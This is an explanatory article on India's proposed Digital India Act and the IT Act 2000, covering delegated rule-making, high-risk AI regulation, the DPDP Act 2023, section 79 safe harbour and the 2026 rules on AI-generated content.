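# India's proposed Digital India Act and the Information Technology Act it was meant to replace

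## The IT Act and the law proposed to replace it

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has proposed the Digital India Act (DIA) to replace the Information Technology Act 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main statute on electronic records, cybercrime and online services. Almost all the public detail comes from MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), a set of 29 slides, and from what ministers have told Parliament and the press. In July 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, told the upper house that the ministry had published no draft for comment, as Indian Broadcasting World reported. No draft is known to have appeared since, and in December 2025 *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) described the project as stuck.

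The IT Act remains the law. Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, an entry on a government legal portal, lists it as in force and calls it India's primary cyber law.

### What the IT Act does

Parliament passed the IT Act in June 2000, and it took effect on 17 October of that year. Much of the original text deals with older laws that required writing, signatures and paper, which left it unclear whether a computer file would do. The opening chapters of the Parliament of India's *Information Technology Act 2000* (2000) settle most of this. Where any law requires writing, an electronic record is enough, provided people can still open it later (section 4). A contract does not become unenforceable merely because the parties made it electronically (section 10A). However, nobody can use the Act to insist that a government office accept an electronic document (section 9).

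Digital signatures, covered by section 3, needed a more elaborate system. Software first computes a "hash" of the document, a short string that is always the same for that document and that no other document can feasibly produce. The signer then signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since. Licensed bodies called Certifying Authorities issue the certificates that tie keys to people.

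The rest of the Act mostly deals with misuse and control. Parliament created a list of computer crimes and amended the Act heavily in 2008. One addition, section 66A, made it an offence to send "offensive messages" electronically, as People's Archive of Rural India's *The Information Technology Act, 2000* recounts; the Supreme Court later struck it down as unconstitutional. Section 69A, which UNODC's *Database of Legislation* reproduces, lets the central government order the blocking of online content. The government must record its reasons in writing. It may act only on listed grounds, such as the security of the state, relations with foreign states and public order, and falsehood by itself is not one of them.

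The Act also covers intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit information on behalf of others. They include telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Section 79 protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour.

### Acts, rules and advisories

Much of what Indian internet companies must do is not in the Act, and the argument over the DIA is hard to follow without knowing the difference between three kinds of document.

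An Act is a law that both Houses of Parliament pass and the President signs. A rule is law that the government makes under a power given by an Act. Section 87 of the IT Act, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, lists the subjects on which the government may make rules, including guidelines for intermediaries. The government must lay each rule before both Houses for a total of thirty days. The Houses can amend or annul the rule until the end of the session that follows those thirty days, but only if both agree, so a government with a majority in either House can usually prevent changes. An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to comply. It does not go before Parliament and cannot create a new legal duty, although a company that depends on the ministry's view of its conduct may hesitate to ignore it.

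Under the Act, for example, an intermediary can lose safe harbour if it fails to remove certain unlawful material "expeditiously" after learning of it or after the government notifies it. The IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 and has amended several times, set the deadline. Since a recent amendment, it has been three hours from a court order or a reasoned government notice, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Digital Addiction Laws, Reaches 11.37L Citizens* (2026). Parliament never voted on the three-hour deadline. An advisory could remind platforms of it or explain how the ministry reads it, but could not lawfully shorten it to two hours.

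### The presentation of 9 March 2023

Chandrasekhar presented the slides in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, and MeitY released them the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act*. The government wanted views on the law's core tenets before it showed anyone a draft, as Inc42's *Will Begin Consultations On Basic Tenets Of Digital India Bill* had reported beforehand. *Explained*, from the Delhi think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, welcomed this as the first consultation at the pre-draft stage. But people could comment only on bullet points.

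MeitY's case begins with the claim that the current framework is "old and dated". Parliament wrote the IT Act before e-commerce and social media mattered in India, and gave it a narrow job. An annexe to the slides sets out seven limitations:

1. It has no comprehensive provisions on users' rights and safety.
2. It recognises few of the newer harms and cybercrimes, and provides no body to raise awareness of them.
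3. It does not treat harmful content differently from illegal content.
4. It has too little on emerging technology, on high-risk automated decisions and on digital monopolies.
5. Its data protection principles are inadequate.
6. It provides no single regulator, dedicated investigator or quick way of settling disputes.
7. It lacks a coordinated response to cybersecurity incidents.

The seventh of these is odd, since the Act already establishes a national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, and a service provider that ignores its directions risks up to a year in prison. The sixth is stronger, as the position on disputes shows.

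The best-known slide compares the internet of 2000 with that of 2023. It shows the number of people online in India rising from 5.5 million to 850 million, and one type of intermediary becoming many. The harms in 2000 were hacking and the like, but by 2023 they included doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and cyberstalking. Internet use has kept growing since. ANI's *Digital India 2.0* (2026) put the number of internet connections at 102.86 crore, or about 1.03 billion, in mid-2026, though connections are not the same as people.

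The slide is less fair as an argument against the law in force. By 2023 the IT Act had been amended, and since October 2009 its definition of an intermediary has named search engines, payment sites, auction sites and marketplaces. A better version of the complaint is that the Act puts these very different businesses under one definition and one liability rule. *Digital India Act* (Avasarala and Phillips, 2023) makes this criticism, calling the existing approach "one-size-fits-all".

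MeitY outlined the proposed Act in a ten-part index. It begins with a preamble and a statement of principles, followed by parts on digital government and the "open internet", by which MeitY mainly meant competition and fair access to markets. The next three parts cover online safety (including "user harm"), intermediaries, and accountability. The last three cover the regulatory framework, emerging technologies and their "guard rails", and miscellaneous matters.

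The bullet points under these headings vary widely in scope. One would curb the power of dominant app stores and advertising platforms, which MeitY accepted might mean changing the Competition Act 2002. Another would make shops check the identity of anyone buying spy-camera glasses. The bullets also include a right to "digital inheritance", without explaining what an heir would inherit. High-risk AI is covered in part of one bullet, and the future of safe harbour is raised only as a question.

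MeitY was more emphatic about disputes, where it saw an "urgent need" for a specialised system to deal with online civil and criminal offences. The system would be easy to reach, give timely remedies and build up a consistent body of cyber law. The existing arrangements are scattered. India Code, the government's database of statutes, lists a 2003 notification that made each state's IT secretary an adjudicating officer under the Act, and a January 2023 notification that set up three Grievance Appellate Committees to hear users' appeals against platforms. MeitY's slide of the current landscape also shows a Cyber Appellate Tribunal, although Parliament removed it from the Act in 2017 and gave its work to the telecom tribunal.

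Suppose a man posts intimate pictures of a former partner. She can complain to the platform and appeal to one of the committees. She would go to the state's adjudicating officer for compensation and to the police for a prosecution. A single forum would help her, but the slides do not cover who would sit in it or what it could order. The main difficulty is combining civil and criminal cases, because criminal trials belong to the ordinary courts. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2023) thought a dedicated adjudicating authority was likely. The Leaflet, a legal news site, noted that the plan might depend on amending the penal code and the code of criminal procedure.

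The last slide before the annexe lists five steps: a comparative study of other countries' laws, a draft bill, consultations, a draft Cabinet note and policy, and the Act. A core team of six, including the minister of state, government lawyers and two outside experts, would do the work. MeitY gave no dates for any step.

### The laws around it

The DIA was meant to be one of several related laws and policies. The framework slide lists the DIA and its rules alongside a Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act), a National Data Governance Policy and amendments to the Indian Penal Code for cybercrimes. Avasarala and Phillips describe a slightly different set, which includes a telecommunications law but no criminal amendments, so it seems the list was not firmly settled even at the time. In August 2023, days after Parliament passed the DPDP Act, *Digital Personal Data Protection Act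 is a world-class legislation* (2023), from the government's press office, PIB, still described the DIA as the Act's "companion legislation".

Because the framework came in pieces, the government could go ahead with some of them and leave the centrepiece undone. Three of the parts that have little to do with AI went elsewhere:

- **Criminal law.** Parliament replaced the whole penal code instead of amending it. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), passed in December 2023 and in force since July 2024, covers obscene material in electronic form (section 294), the stalking of women through their online communications, and cybercrime by organised groups, but has no separate offence of doxxing or cyberbullying.
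- **Online gaming.** The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act 2025 now deals with it, and bans companies from offering games played for money.
- **Digital competition.** A committee under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs published a draft Digital Competition Bill in March 2024, with duties for the largest platforms. The government had not introduced it in Parliament by the end of 2025.

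Ministers' descriptions of the old law changed. By August 2025, MeitY's new junior minister, Jitin Prasada, was telling Parliament that the legal framework, based on the IT Act and the new penal code (the BNS), was "well-equipped" for evolving online harms, according to Lokmat Times' *India well-equipped to tackle evolving online harms, cyber crimes* (2025). The BNS accounts for some of that confidence, but it does not address most of the seven limitations, which were complaints about the IT Act itself.

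### A short Act filled in by rules

The most consequential idea in the slides is probably MeitY's plan for an "evolvable" law with a "principles & rule-based approach". Parliament would enact the governing principles, and the government would write and rewrite the detailed duties as rules. Chandrasekhar had already promised a less prescriptive Act in January 2023, Lele reported in *Digital India Act to be more principle-based*. At the second consultation, in Mumbai that May, he said the aim was to respond quickly without the "painful process" of legislating every time, according to The Leaflet.

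The IT Act itself provides a good argument for this. In 2000 Parliament wrote one technology, the hash and key pair, into section 3. The law did not recognise any other kind of electronic signature until an amendment took effect in October 2009. That amendment also added section 3A, which allows the government to add new signature techniques to a schedule by notification, without a new Act.

Delegating rule-making to the ministry avoids delays in Parliament, but the ministry can still cause its own. The DPDP Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, needed rules before it could operate. The government notified them more than two years later, in November 2025, even though no parliamentary process was holding them up. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, they take effect in phases running to May 2027.

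The objection is that the main choices would move out of Parliament. The Leaflet accepts that some delegation is normal, since legislators have neither the time nor the expertise to settle every technical point. It is concerned about how much the Act would leave open, given that the government had recently used the IT Rules to make contentious changes to internet law. If the DIA's only provision on AI were that high-risk systems must undergo assessment, for example, MeitY would decide whether a bank's loan-scoring program is "high-risk", who assesses it and what happens if it fails, and could later revise those decisions. The problem is greater for online speech, because the government would be writing rules for posts that often criticise it.

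The Constitution loosely limits how much Parliament may delegate to the executive. In its *Delhi Laws Act* opinion of 1951, the Supreme Court held that a legislature may leave details to the executive but may not hand over its essential function, which later judgments describe as choosing the policy and laying it down as a binding rule. Section 3A would pass that test easily, because Parliament set the criteria for a reliable signature technique and left the government to decide only which techniques qualify. Among other things, a technique must link the signature to the signatory alone, and later alterations must be detectable. MeitY said it wanted an internet that was "open", "safe and trusted" and "accountable", words that give far less guidance. But Indian courts have generally upheld broad delegations when they could find some policy in the parent Act, so a DIA with a decent statement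 of principles would probably survive.

A court can also strike down a rule that goes beyond the Act under which the government made it. This check weakens as the Act gets vaguer, because a company that objects to a new duty has to show that Parliament did not authorise it. That is hard to show when Parliament has authorised rules for an aim as broad as a safe and trusted internet.

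## High-risk AI, algorithmic accountability and the data protection law

Parliament would have left more to later rules on AI than on any other part of the DIA, because the slides give so little detail about it. In the main passage, a single bullet under "Online Safety and Trust", MeitY proposes the "definition and regulation" of "hi-risk AI systems" through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". The framework would be used to examine "regulatory models", algorithmic accountability, and AI-based ad targeting and content moderation, and to check for "zero-day" threats (flaws that a system's makers do not yet know about).

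It is unclear how a testing framework would examine a regulatory model, and lawyers have read the rest of the bullet in different ways. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan lists content moderation among the means of regulating high-risk AI. The slide's wording suggests instead that moderation by AI is one of the things to regulate.

Other slides briefly mention that "digital entities" would have to provide algorithmic transparency and carry out periodic risk assessments. They list AI as a type of intermediary, alongside search engines and gaming, and include a "right against discrimination" and "rights against automated decision making" among digital user rights.

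MeitY did not define high-risk AI or list any uses that would qualify. It named no AI regulator, set no standard for systems to meet, and did not say whether testing would come before or after launch. Its slides include "deterrent" and "proportionate" penalties in general, but none specifically for AI. At the May 2023 consultation, Chandrasekhar promised strict treatment of misinformation and high-risk AI together, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation* (2023), so he may have been thinking of fake videos at least as much as loan decisions. Two years later, Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers, could do little more than paraphrase the slides' bullet point on high-risk AI.

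### Three problems under one label

Part of the difficulty is that "high-risk AI" in the slides covers three problems, and they need different laws.

Some risks come from the AI system itself. A model with a security hole is dangerous wherever anyone installs it, so it makes sense to test it before release and repair it afterwards. The zero-day checks address this kind of risk.

Risk also depends on how a model is used. A language model that can do little damage writing shoe adverts is dangerous if a hospital relies on it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Tests of the model alone would not reveal the difference, so somebody has to assess how the hospital uses it.

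Accountability for individual decisions matters even when the system is sound and its use is acceptable. If the hospital's software puts 99 out of 100 patients in the right queue, the other patient still needs to know that software put her in the wrong one. She also needs a reason and a person to review the decision, and an annual risk assessment doesn't provide any of these.

The EU's AI Act handles these in separate provisions. It sorts systems mainly by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and treating others as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and safety components in water and electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. For most chatbots, the only duty is to disclose that the user is dealing with a machine. The Act also sets further duties for the most capable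 general-purpose models, whatever their use, and gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk decisions seriously affect them.

The EU's timetable has changed more than its categories. The bans have applied since February 2025. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026, along with the EU AI Office's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The original text also set August 2026 for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 for the listed uses and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

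### What the data protection law supplies

Parliament passed the DPDP Act five months after MeitY presented the slides, and the Act made some of the ideas in them law. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) applies to digital data about an identifiable person. It places duties on the "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A fiduciary needs the person's consent or another listed ground to process the data (sections 4 to 7), and must keep it secure (section 8(5)).

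Section 8(3) comes closest to algorithmic accountability. If a fiduciary is likely to use personal data to make a decision that affects someone, it must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. The duty covers only the data, so a lender that feeds complete, accurate and consistent data into an unsound model still complies with it.

The Act goes further in protecting children, and closely follows MeitY's slides, which had suggested a mandatory "do not track" rule to keep children out of ad targeting. Section 9 bans tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising directed at anyone under 18, and requires verifiable parental consent before a company processes a child's data. Rule 12 exempts clinics and schools from both requirements for limited purposes. Section 9(2) also forbids processing likely to harm a child's well-being. This provision is unusual in the Act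 because it concerns the effect of the processing, not just how the company obtained or kept the data. Adults have no similar protections, so AI-based ad targeting of adults remains lawful with consent.

A fiduciary must delete data once the person withdraws consent or the purpose has ended, unless another law requires it to keep the data (section 8(7)). Rule 8 of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also requires shopping and social media companies with at least 20 million users in India, and gaming companies with at least 5 million, to erase most data about a user who has been inactive for three years. But the same rule requires fiduciaries to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the government can ask for them. In the ministry's example, an e-book seller must keep a buyer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account.

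The heaviest duties fall on significant data fiduciaries, organisations that the government designates under section 10. It may consider the volume and sensitivity of the data, the risk to people's rights, and matters such as electoral democracy and public order. Under section 10 and rule 13 a designated organisation must:

- appoint a data protection officer based in India, and an independent data auditor;
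- carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every twelve months, and have the assessor report significant findings to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator;
- check with due diligence that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are unlikely to endanger people's rights.

The algorithm check in rule 13(3) may be much narrower than the algorithmic accountability in the slides. It covers software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. It omits "use" and "combination", which are in the DPDP Act's definition of processing. A recommendation feed is probably covered because it displays data, but a program that only calculates a score might not be. It is also unclear which "rights" the check concerns. If they are only the rights in the DPDP Act, such as access and correction, an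 unfair score does not threaten them. The impact assessment has a broader scope, but it also concerns risk to "rights".

Designation also applies to organisations rather than to particular uses of software. A large retailer might have to audit a harmless loyalty scheme, while a small lender might not have to audit a risky model.

The rights that MeitY floated have had mixed fortunes under the Act:

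| Right on the slides | Nearest provision in the DPDP Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To be forgotten | Erasure on request (section 12) | Data that others hold on grounds other than consent |
| To secured electronic means | Security safeguards (section 8(5), rule 6) | Systems without personal data |
| To redressal | Complaint to the company, then to the Board (sections 13 and 27) | Compensation |
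| To digital inheritance | A nominee who can exercise a person's data rights after death or incapacity (section 14) | Any claim to own the accounts or files |
| Against discrimination | None | The whole right |
| Against automated decision-making | Accurate data for decisions (section 8(3)) | Notice, reasons and human review |

### When the duties start, and what happens to the IT Act

None of the duties described above is binding yet. The Act and Rules take effect in three steps. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board began in November 2025. Those on consent managers, registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent, began a year later. Almost everything else starts in May 2027, including sections 8 to 10, the individual rights and rule 13. Counting eighteen months from 13 November 2025, as India Code does, gives 13 May 2027, while Latham & Watkins' *India's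 Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs the GDPR* puts full enforcement a day earlier.

MeitY has tried to speed this up. According to the Takshashila Institution (2026), a think tank, it proposed in January 2026 that some provisions start immediately, including the government's power to demand information from companies (rule 23) and the exemptions for state agencies. Neither does much for users. The main deadline seems not to have moved. In September the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, was still working towards May 2027 and hoped to be ready by December, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). The government has also issued an order that, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), clarifies the requirements for parental consent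 and data audits.

The DPDP Act also amends the IT Act. Indian Kanoon's *Section 44(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) confirms that the Act removes section 43A, which requires a company that negligently fails to protect sensitive personal data to compensate anyone who suffers a loss as a result. The Act also removes section 87(2)(ob), which contains the power to make rules under section 43A and is the basis for the 2011 data security rules. A third change, to section 81, stops the IT Act from overriding rights under the DPDP Act.

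This repeal also does not take effect until May 2027, so section 43A remains law for now. Once it is repealed, victims of a data leak will lose their main statutory route to compensation. The Board will be able to fine a company up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for poor security, but section 34 of the new Act sends the money to the government. MeitY criticised the IT Act's data protection as inadequate in its slides, yet the new Act gives victims less than the IT Act does on compensation.

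### A loan, a diagnosis and a waterworks

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application because its scoring model counted a missed repayment by someone else with the same name against her. The DPDP Act would serve her fairly well. She could ask for a summary of her data (section 11) and have the false entry corrected (section 12). She would have to complain first to the bank, which may take up to ninety days to respond. She could then go to the Board, which has six months to finish an inquiry but can extend that period. The bank might face a fine of up to ₹50 crore, the maximum that the government's Press Information Bureau gives for violations without a specific penalty.

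But if every entry is correct and the model gives a lower score to everyone from her district, correcting her data won't help. Section 11 entitles her to a summary of the processing, which need not explain why she was rejected. She can get some explanation under banking regulation, since the Reserve Bank of India has long told banks to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing. The constitutional right to equality in Article 14, which the slides mention, binds the state, so she could invoke it against a state-owned bank but not a private one.

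Credit scoring would be high-risk under almost any sensible definition, and her complaint fits both the right against discrimination and the right against automated decisions. MeitY did not specify what either right would let her demand. It could have meant reasons, a human review, or a right to refuse automation altogether, which would place very different burdens on a bank. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

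The DPDP Act helps less in the medical case. A man having a heart attack describes his chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot, which tells him that he probably has indigestion. If the company can identify him, his messages are personal data, so it must have his consent or another legal ground for processing them, store them securely and eventually erase them. These duties do not cover the quality of the advice. At most, section 8(3) would require the company's data about him to be accurate, not its answer. If he were 17, section 9(2) might help, but a court would have to accept that processing his data caused the harm. Unlike the 2011 rules, the Act does not treat health information as a special category.

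Under the slides' approach, the chatbot's status would depend on how "high-risk" was defined. If the term meant products that companies sell for medical use, the chatbot's maker could avoid the label with a disclaimer. If it meant any use that the maker could foresee, every general-purpose chatbot would be high-risk, because people ask all of them about their health. The EU has not fully solved this problem. It regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and much of that software counts as high-risk, but the maker of a general chatbot may owe users little beyond disclosure. India's telemedicine guidelines of 2020 bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicine. However, the guidelines are written for doctors and telemedicine services, and they probably do not cover a chatbot presented as neither.

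Finally, an AI system that reads sensors and sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks might put too much chlorine in a town's supply. The DPDP Act would not apply, because section 3 limits it to personal data and the system uses none. The operators' login records are personal data, but protecting them would not prevent an overdose.

The slides offer more here, since they propose quality testing and a search for vulnerabilities, both of which a dosing system needs. But MeitY put them under online safety, and a waterworks is neither an online service nor an intermediary, so a DIA that followed the ten-part index might not have covered it. Existing cybersecurity rules require operators to report attacks on industrial systems to CERT-In within six hours. If a faulty model causes a wrong dose without any attack, the incident falls under water and workplace safety law. In the EU, the same system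 could be high-risk as a safety component in water supply.

### Whether India needs a high-risk category

The waterworks example is probably the best argument for a high-risk category based on use, because such a category could cover a whole class of serious harms that data protection law cannot reach, however well the Board enforces it. Opponents can reply that sector regulators know their subjects better than MeitY does and already have powers over banks, medical devices and power grids. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 take a similar view. This argument is persuasive for credit, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot, which belongs to no sector until someone uses it for a particular purpose, such as asking about chest pain.

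With a list in the statute, companies would also know in advance which systems they must test. The list could become outdated as quickly as the IT Act's original rule on digital signatures did. Parliament could address this with the approach it took in section 3A, by writing the criteria for high risk into the Act and letting the government add uses to a schedule.

The usual objection to a testing regime is its cost. Testing that a large bank could easily afford might put a start-up lender out of business, and MeitY promised start-ups "ease of compliance" in its own slides. Lighter paperwork for small companies would address some of this concern. Exempting them outright would be a mistake, because a borrower rejected by a bad model is no better off when the lender is new. The DPDP Act already permits partial exemptions. Section 17(3) allows the government to exempt start-ups from the accuracy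 duty in section 8(3), the access right and the duties of significant data fiduciaries.

The harder objection is that India may not have anyone to run the tests. The Data Protection Board has existed in law since November 2025, and MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the ministry had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November. Companies that want to be consent managers have been able to apply to the Board since 13 November, according to Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026), even though it has no members to consider their applications. Testing AI systems is much harder than registering companies. Supporters could fairly answer that accredited laboratories and existing regulators would do most of the testing, and that the law could start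 with a handful of uses. But that answer supports a much smaller scheme than the slides imply, and even the EU asked for more time after years of preparation.

A right to reasons and human review would be much simpler to set up, because it requires neither laboratories nor a definition of high-risk AI. Parliament could add it to the DPDP Act for any automated decision that seriously affects a person. It would help the rejected borrower even if her data were accurate, though it would not help the town with too much chlorine in its water.

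## Platform liability and the future of safe harbour

One of the most common complaints about the internet is that one user has posted something harmful about another. Whether the victim can hold the platform responsible depends largely on section 79 of the IT Act, and the data protection law has little to do with such complaints. In its slides, MeitY questioned whether the protection in section 79 should exist.

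### How section 79 works

Safe harbour covers third-party information that an intermediary hosts or makes available. To qualify, the intermediary must pass one of two tests, which Lawgist's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* reproduces:

- It does no more than provide access to a communication system that carries, temporarily stores or hosts other people's information.
- It does not initiate the transmission, select who receives it, or select or modify the information in it.

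An intermediary must also exercise due diligence and follow the IT Rules. For example, every intermediary has to publish its terms of use and appoint someone to handle complaints, and the largest social networks need a compliance officer who lives in India. MeitY has proposed a rule that would make its advisories binding.

The statute joins the two tests with "or", but *Social media users also need a safe harbour* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2026) presents them as if a platform had to pass both. Under the statute's wording, a platform that fails the second test could still try to pass the first, although it would have to argue that a service that recommends videos merely provides access to them.

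An intermediary loses protection if it conspires in the unlawful act, helps or induces someone to commit it, fails to exercise due diligence, or removes the material too slowly. Under section 79(3), as quoted by itlaw.in, the duty to remove material starts when the intermediary has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it. A platform that loses safe harbour is liable only if the victim or the prosecutor proves that it broke some other law, such as the law on defamation.

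In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the 2015 judgment that also struck down section 66A, the Supreme Court held that "actual knowledge" means knowledge of a court order or government notification, not just a complaint. Both the order and the notification must stay within the grounds on which the Constitution allows limits on speech. In a passage reproduced by the digital rights database CYRILLA, the Court explained that companies like Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and would find it very difficult to judge which are legitimate. Stanford's WILMap summary, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, suggests that only an adjudicatory body can trigger the duty to remove content, which overstates the ruling because it leaves out government notifications.

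An official who blocks content under section 69A must follow a set procedure and rely on one of the listed grounds. Section 79(3)(b) contains no such procedure. Singh (2026) reported in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that officials were using section 79(3)(b) to make Meta and X take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse. X challenged this system, including Sahyog, the government portal for sending takedown notices. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025 and X has appealed, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*.

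### What MeitY floated in 2023

MeitY listed AI, search engines, gaming, e-commerce, digital media, streaming services, telecom providers, ad-tech and the largest social networks as types of intermediary. Below the list, it proposed separate rules for each type and asked whether there should be "'Safe Harbour' at all".

The idea of giving different classes of intermediary different duties is fairly modest. A marketplace knows its sellers and takes a cut of each sale, so it can reasonably check for counterfeits, while a telecom company cannot listen to every call. But large companies belong to several classes. WhatsApp, for example, carries private messages and also runs public channels. Rules would therefore probably work better if they applied to each activity rather than to each company.

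MeitY did not answer its second question or suggest a replacement for safe harbour. Its other slides on moderation are hard to reconcile with each other. MeitY reported that YouTube had removed 5.6 million videos in a single quarter of 2022, and said of platforms' efforts in general, "that's not enough". Elsewhere it wanted to regulate platforms' "discretionary moderation" of fake news to protect free speech. Platforms would have to remove more content with less say over what they removed. That makes sense only if somebody else decides what is false, and MeitY did not say who would.

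Industry objected quickly. *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions* reported that Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, which has an obvious interest in the protection, called safe harbour "core to the possibilities of the internet". Participants at the same industry event accepted conditions on the protection, as long as the government did not remove it altogether. The government has since added conditions through the IT Rules, most heavily for AI-generated content.

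### The 2026 rules on AI-generated content

MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules in October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images and video that software has created or altered so that they seem real. This definition does not cover a chatbot's written answers, even misleading ones.

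Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* explains that services offering tools for making synthetic content must prevent users from generating prohibited material and prominently label the rest. They must also attach metadata that lets others trace the content's origin. The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and ensure the label appears. MeitY's draft had required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the final version dropped the fixed size.

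The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content, though the press disagreed about whether the change had already been made. On 6 August 2026, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the three-hour limit as part of a draft out for consultation. A day later, Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) treated it as part of the February amendment.

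Outlook India was right. lawweb.in's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026) identifies the official text as Gazette notification G.S.R. 120(E) of 10 February, which took effect on 20 February. MeitY's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, gave Parliament the same dates in July. The limit covers unlawful content of every kind, and officials can invoke any Indian law, as DW notes, so the "draft" report was also too narrow in describing it as a limit for AI content. The previous limit was 36 hours.

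A separate two-hour limit applies when someone complains about nudity, sexual imagery or impersonation involving themselves, including morphed images. Outlook India reports that the earlier limit was 24 hours. The rule is in tension with *Shreya Singhal* because the duty begins with a private complaint. The government can reply that the rule is part of due diligence, while the Court was interpreting "actual knowledge" in section 79(3)(b). That argument is plausible, but if a platform can lose safe harbour by ignoring a private complaint, the Court's concern about who judges such requests still applies. The concern is greater for a satirical impersonation of a minister than for a nude image.

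The amendment does ensure that a platform doesn't lose section 79 protection by removing content to comply with the rules, as Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* explains. Without this provision, someone could argue that a platform that deletes posts is "selecting" information and so fails the second test.

### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

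In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and whether the government would issue guidelines separating AI services that help users reach other people's content from those that generate their own. Prasada replied that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not say which functions would make a service an intermediary.

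The Act can be read either way on whether safe harbour covers a chatbot's answers. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* sets out the core of the definition of an intermediary, which extends to anyone who provides a service with respect to another person's record. A chatbot receives the user's prompt and provides a service with respect to it, so its maker may well be an intermediary for the prompt. But section 79 protects intermediaries only from liability for third-party information, and the company's own system produces the answer. A search engine that lists links has a much better claim to protection than a chatbot that writes an essay or draws a face, with a chatbot that summarises web pages somewhere in between.

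This causes a problem for the 2026 rules, which place duties on intermediaries that offer generation tools and enforce them mainly by threatening the loss of safe harbour. If a company that makes an image generator is not an intermediary, the duties may not bind it. If it is an intermediary but safe harbour does not cover its output, it has no protection to lose for that output. Listing AI as a class of intermediary, as MeitY did in its slides, would settle whether such companies are intermediaries. It could also let AI companies claim immunity for their own products unless Parliament said otherwise.

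### The proposal of November 2026

The government returned to the question of safe harbour in November 2026. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quoted unnamed officials who wanted to withdraw blanket protection from social media platforms whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with messages would keep the protection. The change would need an amendment to the IT Act and a consultation, and officials described the talks as preliminary.

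The reports differ on how far the change would go. The Indian Express, in a report relayed by Free Press Journal, said that only internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging would keep safe harbour. Read literally, that would also remove it from web hosts and online marketplaces, which may not be the intention. The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) noted that the ministry is also discussing advance notice of changes to platforms' products.

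Officials also want to let victims of deepfakes and non-consensual images ask platforms directly for removal. One told Business Standard that most such removals require a police complaint or a court order. The two-hour rule already lets many of these victims complain directly to the platform. If they are still going to the police, the more likely problem is that platforms ignore complaints or that victims do not know about the rule, and fixing either would not require a new right.

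The main argument for the proposal is that section 79 was meant for carriers, while modern feeds do more than carry posts. A platform that ranks posts has, in the official's words, "an active role in deciding" their fate. Sahasrabuddhe, a former member of the upper house from the ruling BJP, argues that the law dates from an age of passive bulletin boards. He points to Facebook's challenge to a summons from a Delhi Assembly committee after the 2020 riots, in which the Supreme Court did not accept Facebook's claim that it was merely a platform for other people's posts. The Court was deciding whether a committee could call a witness, so the remark does not settle what section 79 means, but it suggests that judges have some sympathy for the argument.

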